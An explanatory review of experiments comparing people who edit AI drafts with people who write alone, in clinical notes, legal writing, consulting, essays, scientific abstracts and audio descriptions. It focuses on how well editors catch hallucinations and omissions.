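The Kyoto trial randomly assigned doctors to write alone or edit AI drafts, and 17 finished. Each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six fictional eye patients. Doctors writing alone had a template with the same headings as the AI drafts, and both groups could copy text from the patient's record. The AI system, built on a small Google model, filled in the template with facts from the record.

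The Kyoto scores are the best clinical evidence that a poor draft can lead to a better document. Takayama and colleagues suggest that doctors can give more attention to judging the content when the draft spares them the work of finding and arranging the facts. Doctors and AI systems also make different mistakes, which may help. If the draft includes a test result that the doctor would have forgotten, and the doctor removes a diagnosis that the AI invented, the final summary is better than either would have produced alone.

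The advantage was statistically clear for referral letters but not for discharge summaries, once the analysis accounted for each doctor writing several documents. Editing did not clearly save time. Edited summaries took about a minute less than unaided ones and edited referrals about a minute more, but both differences could be due to chance.

The quality scores have weaknesses too. A single eye specialist scored all the documents for each case, and all five specialists had co-written the paper. They did not know who had written what, but they correctly guessed the origin of 76% of the summaries that doctors wrote alone. The Kyoto department had also helped to develop the software. The trial reports scores instead of counts of errors, so it can't be used to calculate the net difference in errors. The edited documents did better on nearly every scale, including those for accuracy and invented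 content, so good prose alone probably doesn't explain the result.

In Korea, editing had a different effect because the drafts were already good. The doctors made them more concise, but the scores for correctness and completeness fell slightly, perhaps because the doctors cut details that mattered. Median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. But the doctors always wrote from scratch first, so they already knew the cases when they edited, which would have made editing look faster and more accurate. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first assessment of a case, the edited notes no longer had a clear advantage in correctness.

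Song and colleagues also looked for natural errors in the 50 drafts. They found six omissions and one hallucination, in which the AI recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the false treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. One hallucination is too few to estimate how often doctors catch them.

The omissions are more informative because the researchers checked whether the doctors had left out the same facts when writing alone. The doctors had done so in 21 of 36 notes (58%). Even if the editors restored none of the missing facts, the drafts would account for only 15 extra omissions among the 300 edited notes. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers did not search the unaided notes for false statements or for omissions that the AI had avoided.

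An experiment in New York gives more reason for concern. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) asked ten resident physicians to improve summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had two summaries, one drafted by AI and one written by the patient's own doctors. The residents had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit each summary, and did not know which kind they were editing.

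Senior doctors then compared the edited versions in pairs. They found the AI-based accounts more complete, but also more likely to contain false or invented material. The account that began with a human draft was more accurate in 26% of comparisons, the AI-based account was more accurate in 9.5%, and there was no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of them to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

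The New York residents evidently left some of the AI's errors in place, but three minutes is very little time to check an account of a hospital stay that lasted nearly six days on average. They also had not treated the patients, while the doctors who wrote the human drafts had. Everyone edited a draft, so the experiment compares AI drafts with human ones but does not test how residents do when they write from scratch. The AI system was also an early one that worked from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. The hospital and the software's maker, Epic, have since added links from each fact to the note it came from, so that doctors can check it faster.

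*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* found more errors in unedited AI summaries of 100 hospital stays than in doctors' own, although the potential for harm was low in both. The paper concludes that AI summaries may be a reasonable option after human review. The Kyoto trial supports that conclusion, but the New York experiment shows how review could fail when the editor is hurried and doesn't know the patient.

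### Visit notes

Much of the evidence on outpatient notes compares clinicians' notes with unedited notes from AI scribes. RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports that researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. The AI notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The researchers recommend using AI scribes only for drafts that a clinician then edits.

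The Kyoto drafts also scored below unaided work and still led to better documents, so the lower scores don't show that clinicians should write their own notes. But visit notes may be harder to repair than discharge summaries, because they draw on a conversation rather than a written record that the editor can search. If the AI leaves out a symptom the patient mentioned in passing, the clinician has to remember it or go back to the recording.

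Review removes many errors from visit notes and similar records. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some of those errors were probably misheard words, which often look odd on the page, so the same reviewers might catch a smaller share of an AI scribe's omissions. *For the record* also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, and a busy clinic may not have that time.

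## Trials of AI assistance in legal writing

Three randomised trials have compared law students who had AI help with law students who wrote on their own. AI made most tasks faster, and newer tools also raised the quality of the work. It is much less clear whether AI reduced errors, because the researchers planted none and mostly graded quality instead of counting mistakes. In the one trial with hallucination counts, students using a general-purpose AI model left 11 hallucinations in their work, compared with four for students without AI.

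Unlike most of the clinical experiments, these trials had proper comparison groups that worked without AI. The students with AI could ask a chatbot or a research tool for a whole contract, a better paragraph or an explanation of a case, so not all of them started from a draft. The trials therefore measure the effect of having AI available, which includes more than correcting AI drafts.

### GPT-4 and the work of a junior lawyer

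Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first of the trials at the University of Minnesota in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They enrolled 60 students and recent graduates, replaced most of the 22 who dropped out, and ended with 59. Each participant did four writing tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without. One group used GPT-4 to write a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and a contract between a homeowner and a house painter. The other used it to write a page of an employee handbook and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergen warning.

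The students first watched about two hours of training videos, which advised them to think through each assignment before using GPT-4. The researchers paid them a flat fee and told them to work as if the client wanted a small bill. For each task, one researcher graded all the work against a rubric, without knowing who had written it or who had used GPT-4.

| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Change in grade | Minutes without | Minutes with | Time saved |
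|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | +0.17 | 161 | 122 | 24.1% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | +0.24 | 70 | 48 | 32.1% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.07 | 37 | 29 | 21.1% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.07 | 244 | 216 | 11.8% |

Grades are on a four-point scale, where 3.0 is a B. Grades on the contracts improved by about two-thirds of the step from a B to a B+, the only statistically significant change in grades that Choi and colleagues found.

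Even that improvement could be due to chance. The published confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be with 59 students in each condition, but each task had only about 30 students with GPT-4 and 30 without. Recalculated for groups of that size from the published standard deviations, the interval for the contract runs from about 0.01 points worse to 0.49 points better. After the same recalculation, the time savings are still clear on every task except the memo.

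GPT-4 helped students least with the memo, which required them to read four court cases. The version they used accepted only two or three pages of text at a time, so they had to paste in the cases piece by piece. Current models can take in all four cases at once, so the memo result is little evidence of how much they would help. The memo was also always the last task, and the researchers acknowledge that AI may have been less useful by then.

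The flat fee gave students a reason to finish quickly, which may have exaggerated the time savings. Lawyers who bill by the hour have the opposite incentive. The fee may also have encouraged some students to submit GPT-4's text with little checking. If so, their grades did not clearly suffer, though work with serious mistakes can still get a good grade.

### Larger gains for weaker students

Weaker students benefited more from GPT-4 on the complaint and the contract, the two tasks where it helped most. Choi and colleagues measured this by using students' grades on an unaided task to predict their grades on another task. A student who scored one grade point higher than another on the unaided task would be expected to lead by 0.66 points on the complaint if both wrote it without AI, but by 0.16 if both used GPT-4. On the contract, the expected lead fell from 0.56 to 0.19. GPT-4 made little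 difference to the lead on the other two tasks.

This fits the error formula, in which weak writers can gain the most from a mediocre draft. The grades can't confirm that explanation because they don't separate errors from style or organisation.

Before seeing their grades, the students also ranked the tasks by how much GPT-4 had helped, and their ranking exactly matched the changes in grades. The doctors in the Baltimore–Washington experiment were much less perceptive about their drafts, but they had to spot specific errors, which is harder than recognizing that a chatbot is better at contracts than at memos.

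*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) reported an earlier experiment that was closer to editing. Students used GPT-4 to help generate answers to law school exams, then reviewed and changed them as they saw fit. GPT-4 improved scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class gained about 45 percentile points, while those at the top lost about 20. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because a student at the very top can only fall. The groups were also imperfectly matched, according to the later paper.

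### Newer tools and better grades

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, run in October 2024 with upper-level students at the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. It compared work done with each of two AI tools to work done without AI. One tool was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Vincent uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it retrieves relevant cases and statutes from a legal database and bases its answer on them.

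Each student completed six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), describes how three groups rotated through the conditions so that every task had students in each condition. Law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the students reported how long each task took.

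The researchers filed the registration on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after the experiment ended. A plan filed that late gives weaker protection against choosing outcomes to suit the results.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) summarizes the main results of the March 2025 draft paper.

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
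| Tasks with higher overall quality | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gain in quality on those tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Tasks completed faster | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Time saved on those tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |

The improvements in quality came in litigation-related tasks. Neither tool improved the one transactional document, a non-disclosure agreement, although GPT-4 had helped most with a contract in the first trial. Productivity rose most when students wrote persuasive letters or analysed a complaint. O1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three of the six tasks, whereas Vincent mostly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism.

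Of the grades, the accuracy scores come closest to measuring errors, and they were mixed for both tools. According to LawNext, the exception was that o1-preview made students more accurate when they analysed a single document supplied with the assignment. This may be because a student can check a statement about one complaint much faster than a statement about the law as a whole.

Accuracy also made up only a fifth of the overall quality score, so the reported gains in quality do not show whether errors increased, decreased or stayed the same.

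The productivity figures are even harder to interpret. The published paper reports gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks, but it defines productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes spent. By that measure, a poor memo that scores 3 and takes 30 minutes is more productive than a good one that scores 6 and takes 75, even though a client who has to rely on the memo would prefer the good one.

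Two law firms and the two law schools funded the trial. OpenAI and vLex, which made Vincent at the time, gave the students free access to their tools but gave the researchers no money.

### Hallucinations with and without AI

vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release, quotes the draft paper's count of hallucinations. There were 11 in the work done with o1-preview, three in the work done with Vincent and four in the work done without AI. A company has an obvious interest in publicising such a result, but LawNext reports the same figures for the two tools, and the abstract of the published paper agrees that Vincent did not add hallucinations.

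These numbers are very small relative to the number of assignments. If 127 students each completed two tasks per condition, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work. That makes one hallucination for every 23 pieces written with o1-preview, every 64 written without AI and every 85 written with Vincent. Work written with o1-preview therefore had about 0.03 more hallucinations per document than work written without AI, or one extra in every 36 documents.

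The difference between 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and four without AI could be due to chance. If o1-preview had no effect, 15 hallucinations would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time. Vincent's three hallucinations, compared with four without AI, are not evidence that it reduces them, but they do suggest that a research tool grounded in real sources need not cause a large increase.

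The four hallucinations in unassisted work are the baseline for judging the other two counts, whatever caused them. Although "hallucination" usually describes something an AI system invents, a student can also misremember what a court decided or attach a quotation to the wrong case. Some students may also have used AI against instructions.

Neither vLex nor LawNext explains how the researchers looked for hallucinations, which matters as much as the totals. A grader who looks up every citation will find invented cases, but may miss a real case that doesn't say what the student claims. The registration did not list hallucinations as an outcome. The draft paper also included an unblinded review of the students' writing. If the count came from that review, the reviewers knew which students had used AI and may have checked those students' work more carefully.

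The count covers only the hallucinations that remained in the final work, so it doesn't measure how many the tools produced or what share the students removed. It also excludes omissions. *From Process to Evidence* reports a New York judge's complaint that AI-written filings often ignore binding appeal court decisions. A memo could have that fault without containing any hallucinations.

Reports differ on how many students took part. The figure is 127 in LawNext, in Needham's (2025) *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, and in Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, all of which describe the 2025 draft. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, which refers to the published paper. The difference could be a misprint or a change between versions. The researchers had planned for 153 students.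 Using 137 instead of 127 would barely change the hallucination rates.

### Drafting first, then working without AI

The third trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, April 2026), bears on whether people need to write a first draft to understand the material. It involved about 100 law students and concerned an obscure area of property law, the restrictions that can bind later owners of movable goods.

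The first task was a memo of about 750 words summarising the law from five sources. Half the students worked alone. The others uploaded the sources to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to work out the legal rule. They were told to check its answer against the sources and ask follow-up questions, which is much closer to correcting an AI draft than anything the first two trials required. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students with AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner.

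A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for unaided students to absorb the material and write about it. One of the researchers replied that they had enough time, since the sources came to only 12 pages and unaided students used 69 minutes on average. But because nobody could use more than 75 minutes, that average suggests that many students were still working near the end, which supports the objection at least as well as the reply. AI may therefore have helped partly because students without it were short of time.

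Both groups then worked without AI. They answered six multiple-choice questions from memory, then wrote a second memo that applied the law to a new set of facts. Students who had used AI earlier did no worse on the questions and better on the memo, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse.

In an interview with the American Arbitration Association, Schwarcz attributes this advantage to a better understanding of the law. The advantage disappears once the analysis accounts for how well each student did on the first memo. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that students could consult their first memo while writing the second. Those who had used AI therefore had a better document to refer to, which could explain the advantage even if they understood the law no better. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving everyone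 the same correct summary before the second memo.

### When AI revises a human draft

In the last task, every student had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos tended to improve, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Here a person wrote the draft and AI did much of the editing, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Any new errors came from the AI's changes, and the student had to notice them in a text they already knew.

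The researchers had expected AI to improve everyone's memo. Schwarcz attributes the decline to students being tired after nearly three hours, having little time and deferring too much to Gemini, whose wording changes can make a careful argument less precise. Writers may miss such changes because they already know what they meant. Schwarcz calls this explanation speculation, and adds that strong students benefited from AI in the trial with o1-preview and Vincent, where they weren't polishing a finished memo.

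Some of the pattern could also come from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. A memo with a very high score is probably good, but it may also have had a generous grader. If someone graded the same memo again, its score would probably fall a little, and a very low score would probably rise.

Let r be the reliability of the grading, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between memos. If revision improves every memo by g points, the expected change in a memo's score is

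g − (1 − r)(first score − average score).

If r is 0.8 and revision improves every memo by two points out of 100, memos that first scored 15 points above the mean would lose one point on average, and those that scored 15 points below it would gain five. Weak memos would seem to improve and strong ones to get worse, even though the AI had helped them all equally.

Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because a student who wrote an unusually good memo by luck still has that memo when the revision starts. Only luck in the grading can disappear, and even that might affect both scores if one grader marked both versions together. But regression could produce a modest fall, and Midwest Frontier AI quotes the paper as finding "a modest deterioration" in many cases.

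The revision task had no unassisted group, so its results can't settle the question. That would have required some students to revise without AI, or graders to mark some unchanged memos twice. The first trial's finding that GPT-4 narrowed the gap between students is less open to this doubt, because Choi and colleagues compared predictions with and without AI, and luck in grading would weaken both predictions. The revision trial suggests that AI revision harms good legal writing, but its evidence isn't strong enough to justify a firm banning the practice.

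### Trials outside the classroom

All three trials used law students, whose work may resemble that of new lawyers but not experienced ones. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), Schwarcz writes that correcting AI work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, or produced worse results, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. Schwarcz thinks newer tools have changed this, and expects senior lawyers to get more from AI than juniors because they are better at judging its output. Testing this last idea would mean paying about 100 lawyers for three hours each, which Schwarcz has not been able to afford.

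No randomised trial appears to have compared practising lawyers writing with and without an AI draft. The closest study is a small one by Tan and colleagues, which Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Four software lawyers used a specially trained model to check whether datasets complied with their licences. They saved substantial time, but the study did not measure changes in accuracy.

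Worledge and colleagues ran a larger experiment on reviewing court files, and it measured errors better than any of the writing trials did. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, court lawyers spend about four minutes on each debt case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. The researchers had at least three law students independently check each of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They concluded that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and reduced the amount in 10%. Another kind of fault, which should have led to corrected paperwork, appeared in 32%.

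Legal work done without AI can contain many errors. In one experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without an AI assistant that recommended whether each requirement was met and quoted the relevant passage from the file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On requirements that involved searching through many pages, the assistant cut errors by as much as 62%. This is good evidence that AI can reduce human errors when it points to the source, but the students were making yes-or-no decisions, not correcting prose.

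In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students AI summaries of legal complaints, AI highlighting in the complaints, or neither. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, possibly because students who didn't trust them still had to read the complaints.

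In a much larger trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and general training on law and technology, and the third received only the general training. JudgeGPT drew on Pakistani statutes and court rulings, and judges used it mainly for legal research and help with writing.

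Districts with more judges in the group trained to use JudgeGPT resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and a language model rated the judges' opinions slightly higher for quality.

These results make a large decline in the quality of the courts' work less likely, but neither measure counts errors. A person who loses because of a judge's mistake may not know about it or be able to afford an appeal. A language model can rate an opinion highly without checking whether the cited cases support the decision, although experts had validated the ratings that Mehmood and colleagues used. The training steered judges towards polishing and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to check, so the results might have been worse if more judges had asked JudgeGPT what the law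 was.

No legal experiment appears to have planted errors in AI drafts either, with or without an unassisted group. So nobody knows what share of false statements lawyers catch when editing an AI memo, even though courts have punished lawyers for filing invented citations. An experiment could use the Los Angeles files, whose faults are already known. Some court lawyers would write a short report on each case from the file alone, and others would correct an AI report that misstated a payment date or failed to mention that the debt was too old to collect.

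## Experiments with consultants, researchers and novice writers

Management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem gave the wrong answer more than twice as often as consultants who worked alone. This is the clearest experimental evidence that AI help can make professional work less accurate, but the researchers chose the problem because GPT-4 handled it badly. Experiments with essays, scientific abstracts and video descriptions used more ordinary tasks. Editors in these experiments often kept most of a draft's wording and sometimes its errors, but the researchers mostly measured wording and quality, not the number of false statements.

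### Consultants and a problem GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The results first came out in September 2023, and the experiment used the version of GPT-4 available that April. About half of the consultants (373) worked on a case like the ones the firm uses in job interviews. They had to tell the chief executive of an invented company which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

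All the consultants first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

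On average, consultants with GPT-4 were about 19 percentage points less likely to be right, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The comparison is also cleaner than most in medicine and law, because the control group had no draft or template and each recommendation was either right or wrong, whereas the legal trials relied mainly on grades. The consultants were professionals doing familiar work, and poor performance could reduce their bonus.

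The consultants with AI were faster and less accurate, as the over-trust model predicts. They saved an average of about nine minutes each, or roughly 48 minutes saved for each extra wrong recommendation. Few companies would accept that trade when choosing which brand to invest in.

Training seems to have lowered accuracy further. The trained group was about 11 points less accurate than the group given GPT-4 without training, though this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps learning how to get good answers from GPT-4 made consultants more likely to believe the one it gave them.

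The wrong recommendations were also persuasive. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored how clear, coherent and convincing each argument was. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 without AI and, after statistical adjustment, roughly 7 with it. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged 6.0, so a chief executive who judged by the quality of the argument would tend to prefer a wrong answer written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

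The consultants had a chatbot rather than a finished draft to correct. Some may have copied GPT-4's recommendation, while others may have written their own after reading its analysis. The experiment therefore measures the harm from having a misleading assistant, not just the errors people miss when they edit.

### Why one problem cannot show how often AI does harm

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested and revised the case several times before the experiment to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it. When they gave the model the instructions, the data and the interviews, it reached the wrong conclusion.

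This choice almost guaranteed that AI would not improve accuracy. In the formula from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, a worker whose AI system is always wrong is right with probability φp_w, where φ is the share of the AI's failures that the worker detects and p_w is the worker's accuracy alone. The worker can therefore do no better than working alone, and can match that accuracy only by detecting every failure. If GPT-4 was wrong every time, the consultants detected about 84% of its failures without training and 71% with it. These rates would be excellent in most of the proofreading experiments, but here they still left the consultants less accurate than those working alone.

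Researchers would need a random sample of consultants' work to find out how often AI does harm. If five tasks in every hundred were like this one, AI would add about one wrong answer in those five, and it might prevent more than one in the other 95.

The other 385 consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 handled well, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe and drafting a press release. With AI, they completed more of the tasks, worked about a quarter faster and raised their average grade from 4.4 to about 5.8 out of 10. But these tasks had no single correct answer, so the grades don't show how many errors AI prevented.

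*Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online lesson on writing with AI, cites similar gains in an experiment with 453 professionals, where access to a chatbot cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised graded quality by 18%.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call their reliance on a single hard task an inherent limitation. With 373 people, they could estimate the harm on this problem fairly precisely, but not the harm on other problems. They also note that a new model can make any given task feasible for AI. Current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of April 2023, so the 19-point loss is a poor estimate of how AI would affect consultants working on the same case today. It is still good evidence that using AI can make people perform worse on a problem it gets wrong.

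### Better grammar can hide worse facts

AI drafts usually have good grammar even when their facts are wrong. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 379 people write an essay or story of 200 to 250 words. Some wrote alone, and some had ChatGPT polish text they had written. Others started from a ChatGPT draft, asked for changes, and combined its text with their own in a final version.

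Both kinds of help improved grammar and saved time, especially on essays. But people who started from a ChatGPT draft were less willing to take responsibility for problems in the text, such as misinformation. Even so, participants would on average give up $0.85 of a $3 fee to have ChatGPT write the first draft.

The groups were not strictly comparable, because participants chose how to work. Each could take $3 to write alone or a randomly set fee between $1.50 and $4.50 to write with one kind of AI help. People who were confident in their writing generally valued the help less, so the group that wrote alone probably included more than its share of good writers. A simple comparison of the groups would then understate how much ChatGPT improved grammar.

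An edited AI draft can be more grammatical but less accurate than a text written from scratch. Language models learn from mostly well-formed text, so their sentences are nearly always grammatical, whether or not they are true. People writing alone make more grammatical mistakes, but they can leave out claims they aren't sure of. Editors also catch misspellings much more often than errors of meaning.

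The table applies the error formula to each kind of mistake in an invented set of short articles, assuming editors introduce no new errors.

| | Errors in the AI draft | Share caught | Left after editing | Left when writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | 0.2 | 80% | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| False statements | 2.0 | 40% | 1.20 | 0.5 |
| All errors | 2.2 | | 1.24 | 4.5 |

The articles edited from an AI draft contain 72% fewer errors overall than those written from scratch, but more than twice as many false statements. Counting every mistake equally, or counting only grammar mistakes, would therefore favor the AI draft. Readers who act on the facts would be better off with the articles written from scratch, despite their typos. Similarly, in the consulting experiment, AI made the arguments more coherent but the recommendations less accurate.

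### Abstracts written by people and by AI

People may leave an AI draft largely unchanged because a machine wrote it, or simply because they didn't write it themselves. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* describes a trial that helps separate these explanations. Each author received a scientific abstract written by either a person or AI, and the experimenters told only some authors which it was. The authors revised the abstracts for an imaginary conference, with payments meant to encourage good work. Other researchers then voted to accept or reject the abstracts without knowing their source.

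When authors didn't know who had written the text, they made fewer changes to the AI abstracts, which they also found more readable. When they did know, they edited both kinds by similar amounts. In one example, authors revised versions of the same abstract about software for shaping 3D objects. The figures are edit distances, which measure how much the text changed.

| | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
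|---|---|---|
| Human-written version | 300 | 100 |
| AI-generated version | 99 | 120 |

Across the trial, authors changed an abstract less when they knew that a person had written it, perhaps out of respect for a fellow researcher. Knowing that AI had written it made little difference. This counts against a simple version of automation bias, in which people accept a text because it comes from a machine. If that were the main reason for light editing, authors should have edited less when they knew the abstract came from AI.

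The human-written abstracts showed that authors can change a colleague's work as little as they change AI text, so the modest edits to the AI abstracts need not reflect complacency about AI. The trial had no group that wrote abstracts from scratch, so it can't show how editing a draft compares with writing one.

The source of the abstract made no difference to the reviewers' verdicts. This is consistent with the possibility that authors changed the AI abstracts less because those abstracts needed less work. But reviewers can vote to accept an abstract without checking its facts, so an accepted abstract could still exaggerate a result.

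Acceptance was related to how much the authors edited. When authors knew an abstract was AI-generated, careful changes to its style seemed to improve its chances of acceptance. But authors chose how much to edit, and those who took more trouble may also have been better writers. To test whether the extra editing itself helped, the experimenters would have had to assign some authors to edit more than others.

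Disclosure can also change the kind of edit people make. In data on similar abstracts from *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), when authors with at least a master's degree knew that a text came from AI, restructuring fell from 38% of their edits to 22%, while substitution rose from 23% to 41%. Authors with less education showed no clear change in either. Replacing a few words in a false claim may improve the sentence without correcting the claim, although replacing the right word can sometimes be enough to correct it.

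### Beginners describing videos for blind viewers

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* reports an experiment that compared writing from scratch with editing both good and bad AI drafts. Thirty beginners wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each worked on five videos of about two minutes, writing one description from scratch and editing two weak AI drafts and two better ones. The weak drafts came from the instruction "describe the scene" alone. For the better ones, the AI system also had professional guidelines, a transcript of the soundtrack and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

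To keep the sessions short, the researchers had participants write from scratch only for two easy cooking videos. On easy videos, they averaged 38 minutes from scratch, 30 with a weak draft and 14 with a better one.

The most useful evidence about errors is that both AI drafts for one cooking video left out the on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder.

| Starting point | Final descriptions with the baking powder |
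|---|---|
| No draft | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Better draft | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Weak draft | 1 of 6 (17%) |

Nearly everyone who wrote from scratch included the instruction, so most of the editors who left it out would probably have included it if they had worked without a draft. Most experiments on AI drafts lack this comparison, which shows that the draft's omission led people to leave out something they would normally mention. A gap as large as the one between no draft and the weak draft would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The gap between no draft and the better draft could easily be due to chance.

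The researchers suggest that people with weak drafts missed the baking powder because they had so much else to correct. Editors deleted an average of 11 passages per session from the weak drafts, compared with one from the better drafts. If so, obvious faults in a draft can make less obvious ones harder to notice.

The baking powder is only one example, though, and the researchers didn't sample omissions systematically. Drafts also prevented some omissions. The better draft included the amount of oil. The weak draft left it out, and only three of the six people who edited that draft restored it. Eight participants said that drafts helped them notice things they might have missed. Nobody evaluated the final descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether editing led to more errors overall.

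Most editors also kept two false statements in the better drafts. The draft for a video on folding an origami fish included the instruction to "turn the paper 45 degrees", but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. Participants did correct a more visible mistake in the draft for the same video, which described a horizontal fold as diagonal.

The other false statement was in a neuroscience lesson. The draft described a circle around the centre of a neuron, but the circle was around the centre of the section with the dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Only two of 15 editors revised that description. The catch rates for the two false statements were 8% and 13%, well below the third of faulty drafts that doctors corrected in the Baltimore–Washington experiment. But the researchers picked these errors to show what editors miss, so the rates are not averages.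 Nobody described either video from scratch, and beginners might have made similar mistakes on their own, especially about a neuron.

Some editors introduced errors. One draft described fritters served with chili sauce, and a participant changed this to ketchup. The video showed only a red sauce, but the AI system had taken "chili sauce" from the video's YouTube description. The editing software did not display that description, so the editor could not check the detail and guessed. The editor would have had less reason to make the change if the software had shown where each detail came from.

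Other additions are harder to judge. In a scene from the animated film *Tangled*, a participant wrote that a character was "afraid that he may wake up at any moment". Under traditional guidelines, describers should report what is on screen and let the audience infer feelings, but some newer research suggests that interpretation can help blind viewers. An auditor would need to decide whether such interpretations are errors before counting introduced errors.

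### How much of a draft's wording survives

Editors may fix one problem in a draft while keeping its way of describing things. The weak draft for *Tangled* called Rapunzel "the woman" and left out that she hides behind some clothes. One participant added the missing detail but still called her "the woman". A draft can anchor an edit, meaning that its wording influences even the sentences an editor adds.

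An experiment on essays gives more direct evidence of how much of an AI draft's wording survives editing. In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write a short essay either without AI or with its help in planning, drafting or revising. People in the drafting group wrote their own outline, which AI turned into a draft for them to edit. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, about nine in ten of the AI draft's five-word sequences remained in the final essay, even though these editors changed their text more than people editing their own prose did.

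A five-word run is any sequence of five consecutive words, so a 250-word draft contains 246 of them. Changing one word breaks up to five runs. An editor could break a tenth of the runs by changing five words in different places, or by deleting one sentence of about 20 words. On this measure, the average editor left the draft almost unchanged.

Making few changes may have been sensible. Gero and colleagues found that essays improved as AI contributed more, and a good draft needs little editing. The writers also had little at stake in the experiment, and might have taken more care with a court filing or a letter to a patient.

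People in the drafting group attributed 57% of the finished text to AI and, more worryingly, 27% of the ideas, although they had written the outline themselves. Each idea the AI adds is a claim the writer did not plan to make and may not know enough to check.

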